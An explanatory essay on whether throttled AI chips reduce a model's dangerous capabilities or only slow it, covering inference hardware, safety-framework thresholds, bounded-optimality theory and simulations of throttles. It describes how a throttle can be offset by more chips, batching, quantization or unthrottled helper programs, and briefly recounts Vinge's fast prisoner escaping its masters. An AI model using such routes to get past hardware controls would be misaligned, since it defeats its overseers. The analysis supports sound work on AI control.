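# Does slower inference hardware reduce an AI model's dangerous capabilities, or only its speed?

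## The question and the terms it turns on

Large language models run on specialised chips, mostly in data centres, and can work only as fast as those chips compute and fetch data. Some researchers want to use this dependence as a safeguard. A chip that could restrict part of its memory or data traffic on command, which engineers call throttling, would slow any model running on it, including one that a criminal is misusing or one that has begun to act against its operator. It is less clear what throttling would achieve, partly because writers on AI use the word "capability" for several different things.

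In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent (a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line) searches a piece of software for an exploitable flaw. On an ordinary chip, it writes 50 tokens a second (a token is a unit of text, often part of a word) and finds the flaw after 2.16 million tokens, which takes 12 hours. On a chip that runs at one eighth of its normal speed, the same model writes the same 2.16 million tokens and finds the same flaw, but takes four days.

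If whoever runs the agent is willing to wait, the slowdown only delays the result by three and a half days. If the software's maker closes the flaw 24 hours after the agent starts, the slowed agent will have done a quarter of its work by then and produced nothing usable.

The direct way to answer this question would be to run a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its day, on slower hardware and measure how well it performs dangerous tasks. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The evidence is indirect, and understanding it requires knowing some technical terms.

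### How a model produces text

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, one token is about three quarters of an English word for many popular models, so the agent above writes the equivalent of roughly 1.6 million words before it succeeds.

Inference has two phases, prefill and decode, and Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* why they put different demands on a chip. In prefill, the chip processes all the input tokens in parallel, and its speed is usually limited by how much arithmetic it can do. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

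A decode step involves fairly little arithmetic, but the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory again and again. The limit is therefore memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Ma and Patterson list the newest generation of stacked memory at about 2 terabytes per second for each stack, with eight stacks on NVIDIA's Rubin R100 chip. The decode phase is longer for models that reason at length before answering. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds data the chip is about to reuse, which saves trips to the main memory.

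Two measures of speed are easy to confuse. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that a chip or cluster produces across all the requests it is handling. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second within one answer or one agent's run. NVIDIA measures its inverse, the average time between one token and the next. A chip that serves 100 users at once, at 50 tokens per second each, has a throughput of 5,000 tokens per second and a serial speed of 50. A company that pays for the chip cares mostly about throughput, but whether a single agent can finish a task by tomorrow depends on serial speed.

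The slowdown factor is how many times longer the same computation takes. It is a better guide than the percentages engineers usually use for a loss of performance, because percentages can make a large difference look small. A one-day job takes five days after an 80% cut (a factor of 5) and eight days after an 87.5% cut (a factor of 8).

### Three meanings of "capability"

Ultimate capability is what a model can do with no limit on time or tokens. No test measures it directly, because every test has a limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its paper *More compute, more capability* treats a score that is still rising when the test ends as a lower bound on ultimate capability.

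Capability on a token budget is what a model can do within a set number of tokens. Evaluators like such budgets because tokens are easy to count and are a proxy for test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task.

Capability within a time limit is what a model can do before a stated deadline on stated hardware. In the example, the software maker's repair sets the deadline.

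One identity links them:

**tokens available = serial speed × time allowed × number of parallel runs**

A parallel run is a separate copy of the agent working on the same task at the same time. The table applies the identity to the example agent, with a 24-hour deadline.

| Serial speed (tokens per second) | Time allowed | Parallel runs | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 hours | 1 | 4.32 million |
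| 6.25 | 24 hours | 1 | 540,000 |
| 6.25 | 8 days | 1 | 4.32 million |
| 6.25 | 24 hours | 8 | 4.32 million |
| 6.25 | 2 days | 4 | 4.32 million |

An eightfold slowdown does not change ultimate capability, which is defined without a time limit. Nor does it change capability limited only by a token budget, because the model can still use the same number of tokens. It does reduce capability within a time limit, because the model generates only an eighth as many tokens in the same 24 hours. The operator can undo the loss by waiting eight times as long, running eight copies on additional chips, or combining the two so that the factors multiply to eight.

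The identity is exact arithmetic, but "serial speed" has to be an average over whatever kinds of token the budget counts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) includes the tokens a model reads, writes and reasons with in its budgets. An agent rereads its growing record at each turn, so these totals are much larger than the number of tokens it writes. A throttle that slows decode (generating tokens) but not prefill (reading them) would therefore lengthen a run by less than its effect on decode suggests.

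"Time allowed" means the part of the deadline that the model spends computing. It excludes time an agent spends waiting for programs to compile, websites to respond, or a person to open an email, because a slower chip does not lengthen those waits. Extra chips restore the total number of tokens, but whether they restore the result depends on the task. Eight copies that write 540,000 tokens each do not necessarily get as far as one copy that writes 4.32 million, because each copy can build only on its own tokens.

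Whether a slower chip affects a model's test score depends on the kind of limit the test sets. McFadyen and colleagues found that some tests limit tokens, some limit turns and some limit time. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, typically allows 64,000 tokens, and *SWE-Bench Pro*, a test of software repair, up to 250 turns. A slower chip would not change a model's score on either. *TerminalBench*, a test of command-line tasks, has time limits of up to 3.3 hours, so a slower chip could make the same model fail tasks it would otherwise pass.

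To compare such time limits, McFadyen and colleagues looked at how many tokens agents in their own runs had used by the time each limit would have stopped them. Agents used about 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours, or roughly 610 a second, including the tokens they read. If the model were computing the whole time, an eightfold slowdown would cut that to about 0.9 million. The published limits for *TerminalBench* are equivalent to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens, so the slowdown would take an agent from the most generous limit to slightly below the strictest.

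### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Evaluators use the phrase "dangerous capability" for only a few abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared the policies of twelve AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The threats the policies most often cover are serious help with biological weapons, serious help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could lead to still more powerful models sooner.

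The companies turn these threats into thresholds, some of which specify a length of time. Two thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) do not. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Read literally, this definition includes a model that can do so even if it takes a month.

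By contrast, one of OpenAI's two tests for the "Critical" level of AI self-improvement depends on speed. It requires a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. That example implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. If the model's own work filled all four weeks, an eightfold slowdown would stretch them to 32, and the model would no longer meet the test. The other test, a research agent of superhuman ability, has no time limit. These thresholds may change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

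Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also mixes units in its thresholds for AI research. One threshold is reached when a model's use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Another is reached when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. Throttling a chip affects both cost and pace, since an eightfold slowdown means each token takes about eight times as many chip-hours.

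OpenAI already tracks AI's contribution to its research as a rate. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Slower chips would immediately lower that figure unless OpenAI added more of them to compensate.

### Two answers, and who needs one

Engineers who design safeguards for chips have the most direct interest in this question. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, catalogues 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware, several of which would take years to develop and spread. If throttling reduces only speed, it only delays dangerous uses, and somebody has to be ready to act during the delay. Officials who restrict chip exports by performance have a similar problem, because a buyer may be able to make up for slower chips by using more of them. The question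 also matters to evaluators, because a test that stops a model too early can make it look safer than it would be if a user let it run longer.

One answer is that slower hardware reduces only a model's speed. The chip performs the same arithmetic on the same weights and reaches the same output later. AI companies already sell the same model at different speeds on this understanding. Anthropic offers certain Claude models at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed for a higher price, and its documentation page *Fast mode* states that there is "no change to intelligence or capabilities". If speeding a model up leaves its capabilities unchanged, slowing it down should too. A group with a year to prepare a biological weapon would hardly be hindered if each answer took eight minutes instead of one. On this view, describing slower hardware as a limit on capability encourages people to rely on it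 for protection it can't provide.

The other answer is that speed is part of what makes a model capable. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton proposal for throttling chips, defines capability as a function of both output quality and throughput. The argument for this definition is that slowing an agent gives defenders more time to repair their software and investigators more time to follow up alarms while it is still working, and each extra day costs its operator money. OpenAI also treated speed as part of the threat when it warned in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) referred to attacks at "unprecedented speed and scale".

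Both camps can accept the identity and every row of the table. They disagree about how many dangerous tasks have a deadline that the attacker cannot move, how easily an operator can get more chips, and whether many short runs that divide up the work can achieve as much as one long run. It also matters how much a model gains from the later part of its token supply. An agent that loses seven eighths of its tokens may lose little if most successes come early, but nearly everything if they come late.

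## What a slower chip does to the model's computation, in theory

The argument that a slower chip reduces only a model's speed starts with what the chip computes. To produce one token, the chip turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with the model's weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A small program called a sampler picks one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

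The model's weights and arithmetic determine the probability of each possible next token. Lower memory bandwidth makes the arithmetic units wait longer for the weights, so each token appears later, but a weight of 0.37 is still 0.37 if it takes eight times as long to arrive. By this argument, every possible answer, including a dangerous one, is exactly as likely on a throttled chip as on a normal one. The argument assumes that the arithmetic gives the same results on both chips and that the model has enough time to finish.

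### Do the answers stay the same?

Chips usually store a model's numbers in 16 bits and round whatever doesn't fit, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format, where the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 depends on whether the chip adds the 1.0 last or second. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a difference of that size can change which one ranks higher, and the text that follows may then be different.

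Slowness alone does not change the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, repeated one matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and got identical bits every time. The order changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a chip splits up its sums differently at different batch sizes.

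Throttling could therefore alter a model's answers indirectly. If requests arrive at the same rate but each takes eight times as long, more are in progress at once, and the server batches them differently. An operator who spreads the model over more chips to compensate also changes the order of addition.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this matters by running four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights) on twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With the sampler always taking the most likely token, one model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in a 32-bit format. Each set-up had only one try at each problem, though, so a single answer moved its score by 3.3 points. When the researchers let the sampler choose at random and averaged 64 tries per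 problem, the standard deviation between set-ups fell below one point for all four models.

So the hardware affects which problems a model solves on a given run, but hardly affects how many it solves on average. Similarly, when Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, repeated part of a study on a second type of GPU, 58% of one model's token sequences changed but the study's verdicts stayed the same. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports a drop from 824 to 816 correct answers on school mathematics problems when only the batching changed.

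These tests used small models on short tasks, and none involved a frontier agent that writes millions of tokens. Over a long run, rounding errors have more chances to change what the agent does, but nothing about rounding makes its work systematically worse. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100, which has higher memory bandwidth, than on the L40S.

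Time-outs are a bigger problem for the argument. Many programs abandon a request after a set time, and a model that reasons before answering puts its answer last, so even a time-out near the end can lose the whole answer. Xu and Chen saw a similar effect with a token limit. Their initial set-up gave a small model so few tokens to reason with that a program could not extract an answer from any of 556 test items. In their first two studies, switching the reasoning off raised accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons, mainly because more answers were complete enough to score.

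A model on a throttled chip writes fewer tokens before a time-out cuts it off. The operator can lengthen a time-out in their own software, but not one set by a website the agent has logged into.

### The speed limit for a single answer

Besides the weights, the chip has to read the KV cache for each new token. This is a store of intermediate results for the text so far, and it sits in main memory despite its name. In a formula by the NVIDIA researchers Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, the time for this reading is the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. The chip cannot finish a token before it has read the data, so for one request:

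**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

A chip running a model with 70 billion 8-bit (one-byte) weights must read 70 GB from memory for each token, ignoring the KV cache. NVIDIA's H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, which limits it to about 48 tokens per second (3,350 ÷ 70). A chip with one eighth of that bandwidth is limited to about 6 tokens per second, so a 10,000-token answer takes at least 28 minutes instead of 3.5.

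Real chips can fall well short of this limit. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA chips, one request at a time. With one of these models and a short context (the text the model has to take into account), the L4 reached 81% of its limit and the H100 only 27%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth of 300 GB per second but was only about four times as fast, taking 14.8 milliseconds per token against the L4's 62.3. Part of the lost time was launch overhead, the time the host computer's processor needs to start each of the many small operations that produce a token.

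A regulator who throttles a chip by cutting its memory bandwidth eightfold can't assume an eightfold slowdown, because the cut lengthens only the part of the work that waits for memory. On Chen's H100, that was about 4 of the 14.8 milliseconds per token. If the other 10.8 stayed the same, each token would take about 43 milliseconds, roughly three times as long as before. The slowdown should be closer to eightfold for larger models, which have more to read for each operation, and for software with less launch overhead.

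### Batches, extra chips and the size of the memory

The chip can use each weight it fetches for several requests before fetching the next. With eight requests in a batch, the 70-billion-parameter model still writes each answer at up to 48 tokens per second, but the chip's total throughput rises to about 380 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues calculate that small batches use 1% or less of the main arithmetic units' capacity, so those units can handle many more requests.

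An operator can use that spare room to make up for throttled bandwidth. At one eighth of the bandwidth, a batch of eight requests brings total throughput back to 48 tokens per second, but each answer is still generated at 6 tokens per second. Batching therefore helps with separate attempts at a problem, but not with a single long run. Operators who already fill their batches have no spare room, because each request needs memory for its own KV cache. Davies and colleagues calculate that the cache for one user with a 64,000-token context takes up 15.75 GB on Llama3-405B, and that 32 such users need 504 GB.

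The alternative is to add chips, which an operator can arrange in two ways. In a pipeline, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next chip. This raises throughput but does not speed up any single answer. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips read their slices at the same time, so their bandwidths add up. But the chips have to exchange partial results several times per layer, which takes time.

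Davies and colleagues estimated both measures of speed for Llama3-70B with a 4,000-token context. Going from 8 chips to 128 raised the maximum throughput 17-fold, from 48,000 to 822,000 tokens per second. The maximum speed of a single answer rose only 4.2-fold, from 486 to 2,059 tokens per second, because of the time taken by exchanges between chips. In the formula, each layer requires three exchanges of 1.5 microseconds each. Over the model's 80 layers, these add up to 0.36 of the 0.49 milliseconds that each token takes on 128 chips.

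By the same formula, an operator whose eight chips are throttled to one eighth of their bandwidth could recover most of the serial speed by using 64 such chips. Together, the 64 chips can read data as fast as eight normal ones, and they would write a single answer at about 420 tokens per second, compared with 486 before the cut. An operator who already runs 128 chips would drop from 2,059 to roughly 730 tokens per second. Adding more chips would not help much, since Davies and colleagues stop at 128 because exchanges among more chips take too long. Their formula leaves out software overhead, so real systems would be slower.

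Unlike bandwidth, memory capacity, the number of bytes a chip can hold, determines whether a model fits at all. Sankaralingam's *Serving Intelligence* lists 64 GB for the weights of Llama3-70B and 965 GB for those of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, less than a twentieth of its parameters. A single request therefore reads less data per token than with Llama3-70B, although the whole model takes up 15 times the space. Llama3-70B fits on one 96 GB chip, the size Davies and colleagues assume, while Kimi K2 needs eleven.

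If a throttle disabled half of each chip's memory, Kimi K2 would need about twice as many chips, and an operator without them could not run it in the usual way. They could keep the weights in the host computer's ordinary memory and send them to the chips for every token. Davies and colleagues point out that the link to the host then sets the bandwidth. If that link carried 64 GB per second, the 70 GB model would still run, but about 50 times more slowly, taking 1.1 seconds per token and three hours for a 10,000-token answer. The operator could also switch to a smaller or compressed model, which would be faster but might be less capable.

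### An agent's total time

Because a throttle does not lengthen an agent's waits for programs and websites, the whole task slows down by less than the model does. Let T be the time a task takes on normal hardware, f the share of T in which the model is computing, and s the slowdown factor for that share. The new total is:

**T′ = T(1 − f + f·s)**

With f = 0.6 and s = 8, T′ is 5.2T. In a ten-hour task, the six hours of model time become 48, the four hours of waiting don't change, and the agent finishes after 52 hours. The same throttle makes the task take 1.7 times as long when f = 0.1 and 7.3 times as long when f = 0.9. This calculation is the reverse of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job.

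s must be the slowdown in the model's computing time, which Chen's measurements suggest may be much smaller than the cut in bandwidth. It is also an average over prefill and decode. If a third of the model's computing time goes on prefill, the ten-hour task consists of four hours of waiting, two of prefill and four of decode. If the throttle slows only decode, those last four hours become 32, and the task takes 38 hours instead of 52.

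The formula assumes that the agent never computes while a tool is running. It also assumes that the slowed agent takes the same steps as before, which requires that the task not change while the agent works. An attacker's task often changes, for instance when a defender notices the intrusion and resets the passwords.

### Theories in which speed is part of ability

Computer scientists had a theory of agents in a changing world long before language models. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) criticizes much of AI research for aiming at calculative rationality. A program has this property if it eventually returns the choice that was right when it started computing. A chess program with this property picks the best move but may take 10^50 times too long, in which case it loses a tournament game on time.

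They call a behaviour computable if some program eventually produces the right output, and feasible on a given machine if some program produces it at the right moment. Slower hardware reduces only the speed of computable behaviour, because a slower machine can compute everything a faster one can, but fewer behaviours are feasible on the slower machine.

Under the standard of bounded optimality, an optimal agent runs the program l that achieves the highest value V(l, M, E) in environment E, among all the programs that machine M can run. Because this definition includes the machine, slowing the chip can lower the best achievable value without changing any program.

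One of their examples has three decision procedures, each with a quality and a running time. The last column of the table adds an eightfold slowdown.

| Procedure | Quality | Normal time | Time at one eighth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 16 seconds |
| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 56 seconds |

Russell and Subramanian prove that, with a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is 60 seconds, that procedure is C on either machine, so the throttle does not reduce the value. If the deadline is 20 seconds, the slow machine can finish only A, and the value drops from 0.7 to 0.2. If it is 8 seconds, the slow machine cannot finish any of the procedures.

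They also consider the case where there is no deadline but every second costs something, as it does for an attacker who rents chips by the hour. The value is then the quality minus the cost of the time. At 0.01 per second, C is worth 0.63 on the normal machine and 0.14 on the slow one. The attacker could still wait for the result but might decide it was no longer worth the money.

In ordinary complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, giving a program a machine k times faster is exactly equivalent to giving it k times longer. Russell and Subramanian explain in a footnote that this equivalence breaks down once the value of an action depends on when it happens. Speeding up the machine would then amount to slowing down the whole environment. By the same reasoning, slowing an agent's hardware eightfold amounts to speeding up everyone else eightfold. If a software maker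 closes a flaw in 24 hours, the slowed agent can do only as much computation in that time as a full-speed agent could do in three hours.

The three procedures give all-or-nothing results, but many programs improve their answers gradually. An anytime algorithm has a usable answer whenever it stops, and the answer gets better the longer the algorithm runs. Russell and Subramanian credit the idea to work by Dean and Boddy and by Horvitz in the late 1980s. For example, a chess program can search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move it has found when its time runs out.

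A performance profile, Q(t), gives the quality of a program's answer if it is interrupted at time t. On a machine s times slower, the profile becomes Q(t/s), so the loss in quality depends on how steep the profile is around the deadline. If the program runs A, B and C in turn and the deadline falls at random within ten seconds, the expected quality is 0.25. At half speed it is 0.12, less than half the full-speed value, because only A can finish within ten seconds.

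It is uncertain how well this describes a language-model agent. Russell and Subramanian's profiles never fall, because their agent knows the quality of each procedure and keeps the best result so far. An agent that can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones may gain little from extra time, and would then lose little if its hardware were throttled. Russell and Subramanian's standard is also the best program for a given machine, and an operator may not know which program that is. An operator who does know will switch programs when the machine slows down, say to a smaller model that finishes sooner, and would then lose quality as well as time.

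### Fast minds and better minds

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguishes a mind's speed from its quality. He calls a mind of human quality that runs much faster "weak superhumanity," and one that surpasses humans in more than speed "strong superhumanity." To show the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

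A human-level mind should keep its insight when slowed down, if speeding up a dog's mind does not produce human insight. Vinge mentions the possibility, which he thinks far-fetched, that people might build a human-equivalent machine on weak hardware if they accepted that it would be "literally slow". By this reasoning, a slowed frontier model keeps whatever insight makes it dangerous.

Yet the same essay treats speed alone as a danger. Vinge imagines a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly, and has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within years of the prisoner's own time. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. Slowing the prisoner eightfold would stretch that to about 42 minutes, which still leaves the masters little time to act. If the prisoner were only ten times faster, the ten years would last one year for the masters,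 and the same slowdown would stretch that to eight, so slowing a machine by a fixed factor helps most when its lead in speed is small.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human can do, only faster, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom adds a collective form, made up of many smaller minds, which is best at tasks that divide into parts. An operator who runs more copies of a model to make up for slower chips trades some speed superintelligence for the collective form. This works badly for problems whose steps must be done in order, because the copies can't split up the work, and the guide notes that a collective also loses time on communication.

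Bostrom wrote in a piece for the website Edge that machines' better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than their advantages in processing power and memory. If he is right, slowing the chip reduces the less important advantage.

According to the guide, Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so all three can indirectly carry out the same tasks. This applies on a smaller scale to present-day agents, because a slowed agent can still write an ordinary program, such as one that scans a network for unpatched machines, and that program runs at full speed on ordinary, unthrottled processors.

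## Simulations of a throttled chip and the choice it forces

The most detailed estimates of the slowdown factor used in the formulas above come from the Princeton proposal. In July 2026, Ma, Forzani, Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff simulated an NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre GPU, with parts of its memory system restricted. They used Accel-Sim, which models the chip cycle by cycle. They changed one resource or delay at a time, cutting the resource to as little as an eighth of its normal amount or making the delay up to eight times longer, and recorded how long the same work took.

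The simulated chip ran two matrix multiplications, the type of operation that takes up most of a language model's computing time. One represents prefill, in which the chip processes 4,096 input tokens together. The other represents decode, in which it writes the next token for 128 requests at once. Performance is defined as 1 divided by the runtime, so cutting performance by a fraction Δ multiplies the runtime by 1 ÷ (1 − Δ).

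| Resource at one eighth (or delay at eight times) | Prefill: cut | Prefill: slowdown | Decode: cut | Decode: slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache latency | 3% | 1.03 | 80% | 5.0 |
| L2 cache capacity (associativity) | 80% | 5.0 | 3% | 1.03 |
| L2 response rate | 66% | 2.9 | 19% | 1.2 |
| Shared-memory ports | 63% | 2.7 | 17% | 1.2 |
| DRAM bus width | 34% | 1.5 | 51% | 2.0 |
| DRAM clock | 60% | 2.5 | 68% | 3.1 |
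| Interconnect clock | 87% | 7.7 | 59% | 2.4 |

### Why the two phases respond to different cuts

DRAM is the chip's main memory. The chip's many cores share an L2 cache, which sits between them and DRAM. The throttle lengthens the L2 delay by holding each request in a buffer for a set number of cycles before the cache handles it. In decode, a core has little arithmetic to do between fetches, so it sits idle for the extra cycles. In prefill, a core has many groups of threads in progress and can switch to one whose data has arrived, which hides nearly all of the delay.

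Cutting the cache's capacity has the opposite effect, slowing prefill more than decode. Each piece of data can go into any of 16 slots, called ways, and the throttle closes 14 of them to new data. During prefill, many cores reuse the same blocks of data. With so little space, the cache discards blocks that the cores still need, and the chip has to fetch them from DRAM again. Decode keeps much less data in the cache, so the lost capacity barely slows it.

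Ma and Forzani recommend these two throttles and two others, which limit how often the L2 cache may respond and how many banks of its own scratch memory a core can reach in one cycle. They exclude clock throttles, despite their large effects, because a slower clock also slows software unrelated to AI. Of the four, only L2 latency substantially affects decode speed.

Eightfold L2 latency would stretch the previous section's ten-hour agent task, with its four hours of waiting, two of prefill and four of decode, to about 26 hours. An eightfold cut in L2 capacity would stretch it to about 18. Using both would give about 35 hours if the two slowdowns multiplied. When Ma and Forzani simulated pairs of cuts, most pairs had less effect than multiplying would predict, because one bottleneck hid the other. A few pairs had more effect. In prefill, for example, a smaller L2 cache sends more traffic to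 DRAM, so slowing DRAM as well has a larger effect than it would alone.

The throttles take effect almost at once. The capacity cut takes longest to settle, about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed slots stays usable until other data replaces it. At 1,410 MHz, that is about 57 microseconds (80,000 ÷ 1.41 billion), not the roughly 50 milliseconds stated in the paper.

### A twofold slowdown where the formula suggests eightfold

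In the simulation, cutting the memory bus to an eighth of its width made decode take only about twice as long, whereas the speed limit for a single request implies it should take eight times as long. That limit assumes the chip spends all its time reading from DRAM. When 128 requests share each weight, arithmetic and delays inside the chip take up more of the total time.

In the simulation, cutting bandwidth to one eighth raised the runtime to 2.04 times the original. The chip cannot finish before it has read its data, so at full bandwidth reading took at most about a quarter of the original runtime (2.04 ÷ 8), and the chip had bandwidth to spare. Raising the L2 cache delay eightfold made the operation five times slower. If the runtime rises in a straight line with the delay, waiting for the L2 cache made up about 57% of the original runtime. Ma and Forzani describe small-batch decode as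 limited by memory bandwidth, but their results suggest that this operation was mostly limited by latency.

An agent that shares a chip with 127 other requests would therefore run at about half speed under this cut. An agent running a large model on chips it does not share could slow much more, but the simulations do not cover that case because their smallest batch is 128.

### From two operations to whole models

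To estimate the effect on complete models, Ma and Forzani added up simulated runtimes for the main operations in a model's layers, using the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. All three models followed the pattern in the table, because matrix multiplications account for most of the total and slowed almost identically in each. But attention during decode, the step that reads the KV cache, depends on DRAM bandwidth and was much less sensitive to L2 latency.

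This exception could matter for agents, whose contexts can be dozens of times longer than the simulated requests' average of about 2,000 tokens. Attention time grows in proportion to context length, so longer L2 delays would probably slow such an agent by less than fivefold, and a narrower DRAM bus by more than twofold.

The estimates also leave out the time spent on small operations, gaps between operations and, for a model like DeepSeek-V3 that needs many A100s, traffic between chips. A memory throttle would leave much of that time unchanged. If the unchanged part made up a fifth of each step before throttling, a fivefold slowdown would become a 4.2-fold one.

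A safeguard that severely slowed every program on the chip would be hard to use, so Ma and Forzani also ran six non-AI programs from NVIDIA's sample collection, including scientific computing and graphics. The L2 throttles slowed these programs far less than the targeted AI operation. So did the shared-memory throttle, except on one grid calculation that also depends on shared memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. Even the L2 and shared-memory throttles only separate AI from other software, so throttling a server that is answering 128 people slows it for all of them, even if only one is planning an attack.

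### The argument for throttling as a safeguard

Ma and Forzani's case for throttling has five steps:

1. The risk from an AI rises with its intelligence and with the speed at which it acts.
2. Its capability is proportional to the quality of its output and to its throughput, so more capability means more risk.
3. Capability depends on the hardware available.
4. A throttled AI must therefore either take much longer to deliver the same quality, or keep up its throughput by switching to a weaker model.
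5. Both outcomes reduce the threat: the first gives people time to investigate, and the second leaves them facing a less able opponent.

Much of the second step's conclusion follows from its definition of capability. If capability is quality multiplied by throughput, a fivefold slowdown removes 80% of a model's capability, even though the model can still solve every problem it could solve before. Under the same formula, a model with a fifth of the quality and five times the speed is an equal substitute, even for a problem that the weaker model can never solve.

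The simulations are relevant only to the part of the third step about throughput. Ma and Forzani measured the runtime of individual operations and did not have a model answer questions on the simulated chip. Their study therefore provides values for the slowdown factor s but no evidence about performance on any task.

The fourth step assumes a fixed set of chips and omits the option of keeping the strong model but having it think less. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) found cases where less thinking by a stronger model works better. On competition mathematics, a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 6,000 thinking tokens beat one with 0.6 billion parameters and 18,000 thinking tokens. It was also faster, because running time depends mostly on the number of tokens. Among larger models, though, extra thinking was often the better use of memory.

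Unlike a throttle, a shutdown stops everything on the chip, including the model. Ma and Forzani propose throttling for threats too uncertain to justify a shutdown. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, under which a chip works only if it holds a licence. Ansari discusses a design in which each computation uses up part of the chip's allowance. This would limit the total number of tokens, so waiting would not provide more, whereas a throttle limits only the tokens per second.

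### What it costs to use fewer bits

If an operator switches to a weaker model, whether the fifth step holds depends on how much weaker that model has to be. The mildest change is quantization, which stores the same model's weights in fewer bits so the chip reads fewer bytes per token. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model ran at 23.3 tokens per second in 16 bits and 41.5 in 8 bits. If that gain carried over to a throttled chip, it would nearly cancel a twofold slowdown and reduce a fivefold slowdown to 2.8-fold. An operator who already runs the model in 8 bits would have to use even fewer bits.

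At 8 bits, the loss of ability is small. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming and found that the best 8-bit method lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average. With 4-bit weights, the score of a model with 32 billion parameters fell from 74.5% to 73.7%. With 3-bit weights, the same model lost 3.2 points, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost more than 10.

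Compression reduced accuracy more on harder problems. When Liu and colleagues also reduced the model's intermediate results and KV cache to 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points on competition mathematics and nothing on primary-school problems. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports larger losses, averaging 7% on primary-school problems and often complete failure on competition problems. The loss also seems to depend on the training method. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 3-bit weights, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) lost 15 points on the competition problems, while a model of the same size trained on another model's answers lost 10. Frontier developers use reinforcement learning heavily, so their models may lose more accuracy under compression than the average open model in these studies.

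Agents can hide some of the damage by correcting their mistakes. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave coding agents 115 competition problems and a tool for running their programs, and found no statistically significant loss from 4-bit weights. The largest drop, from 13.9% to 10.7%, was nearly a quarter of that model's successes, so the test may have been too small to detect a real loss. The researchers also left out the hardest problems because every version of every model scored zero on them.

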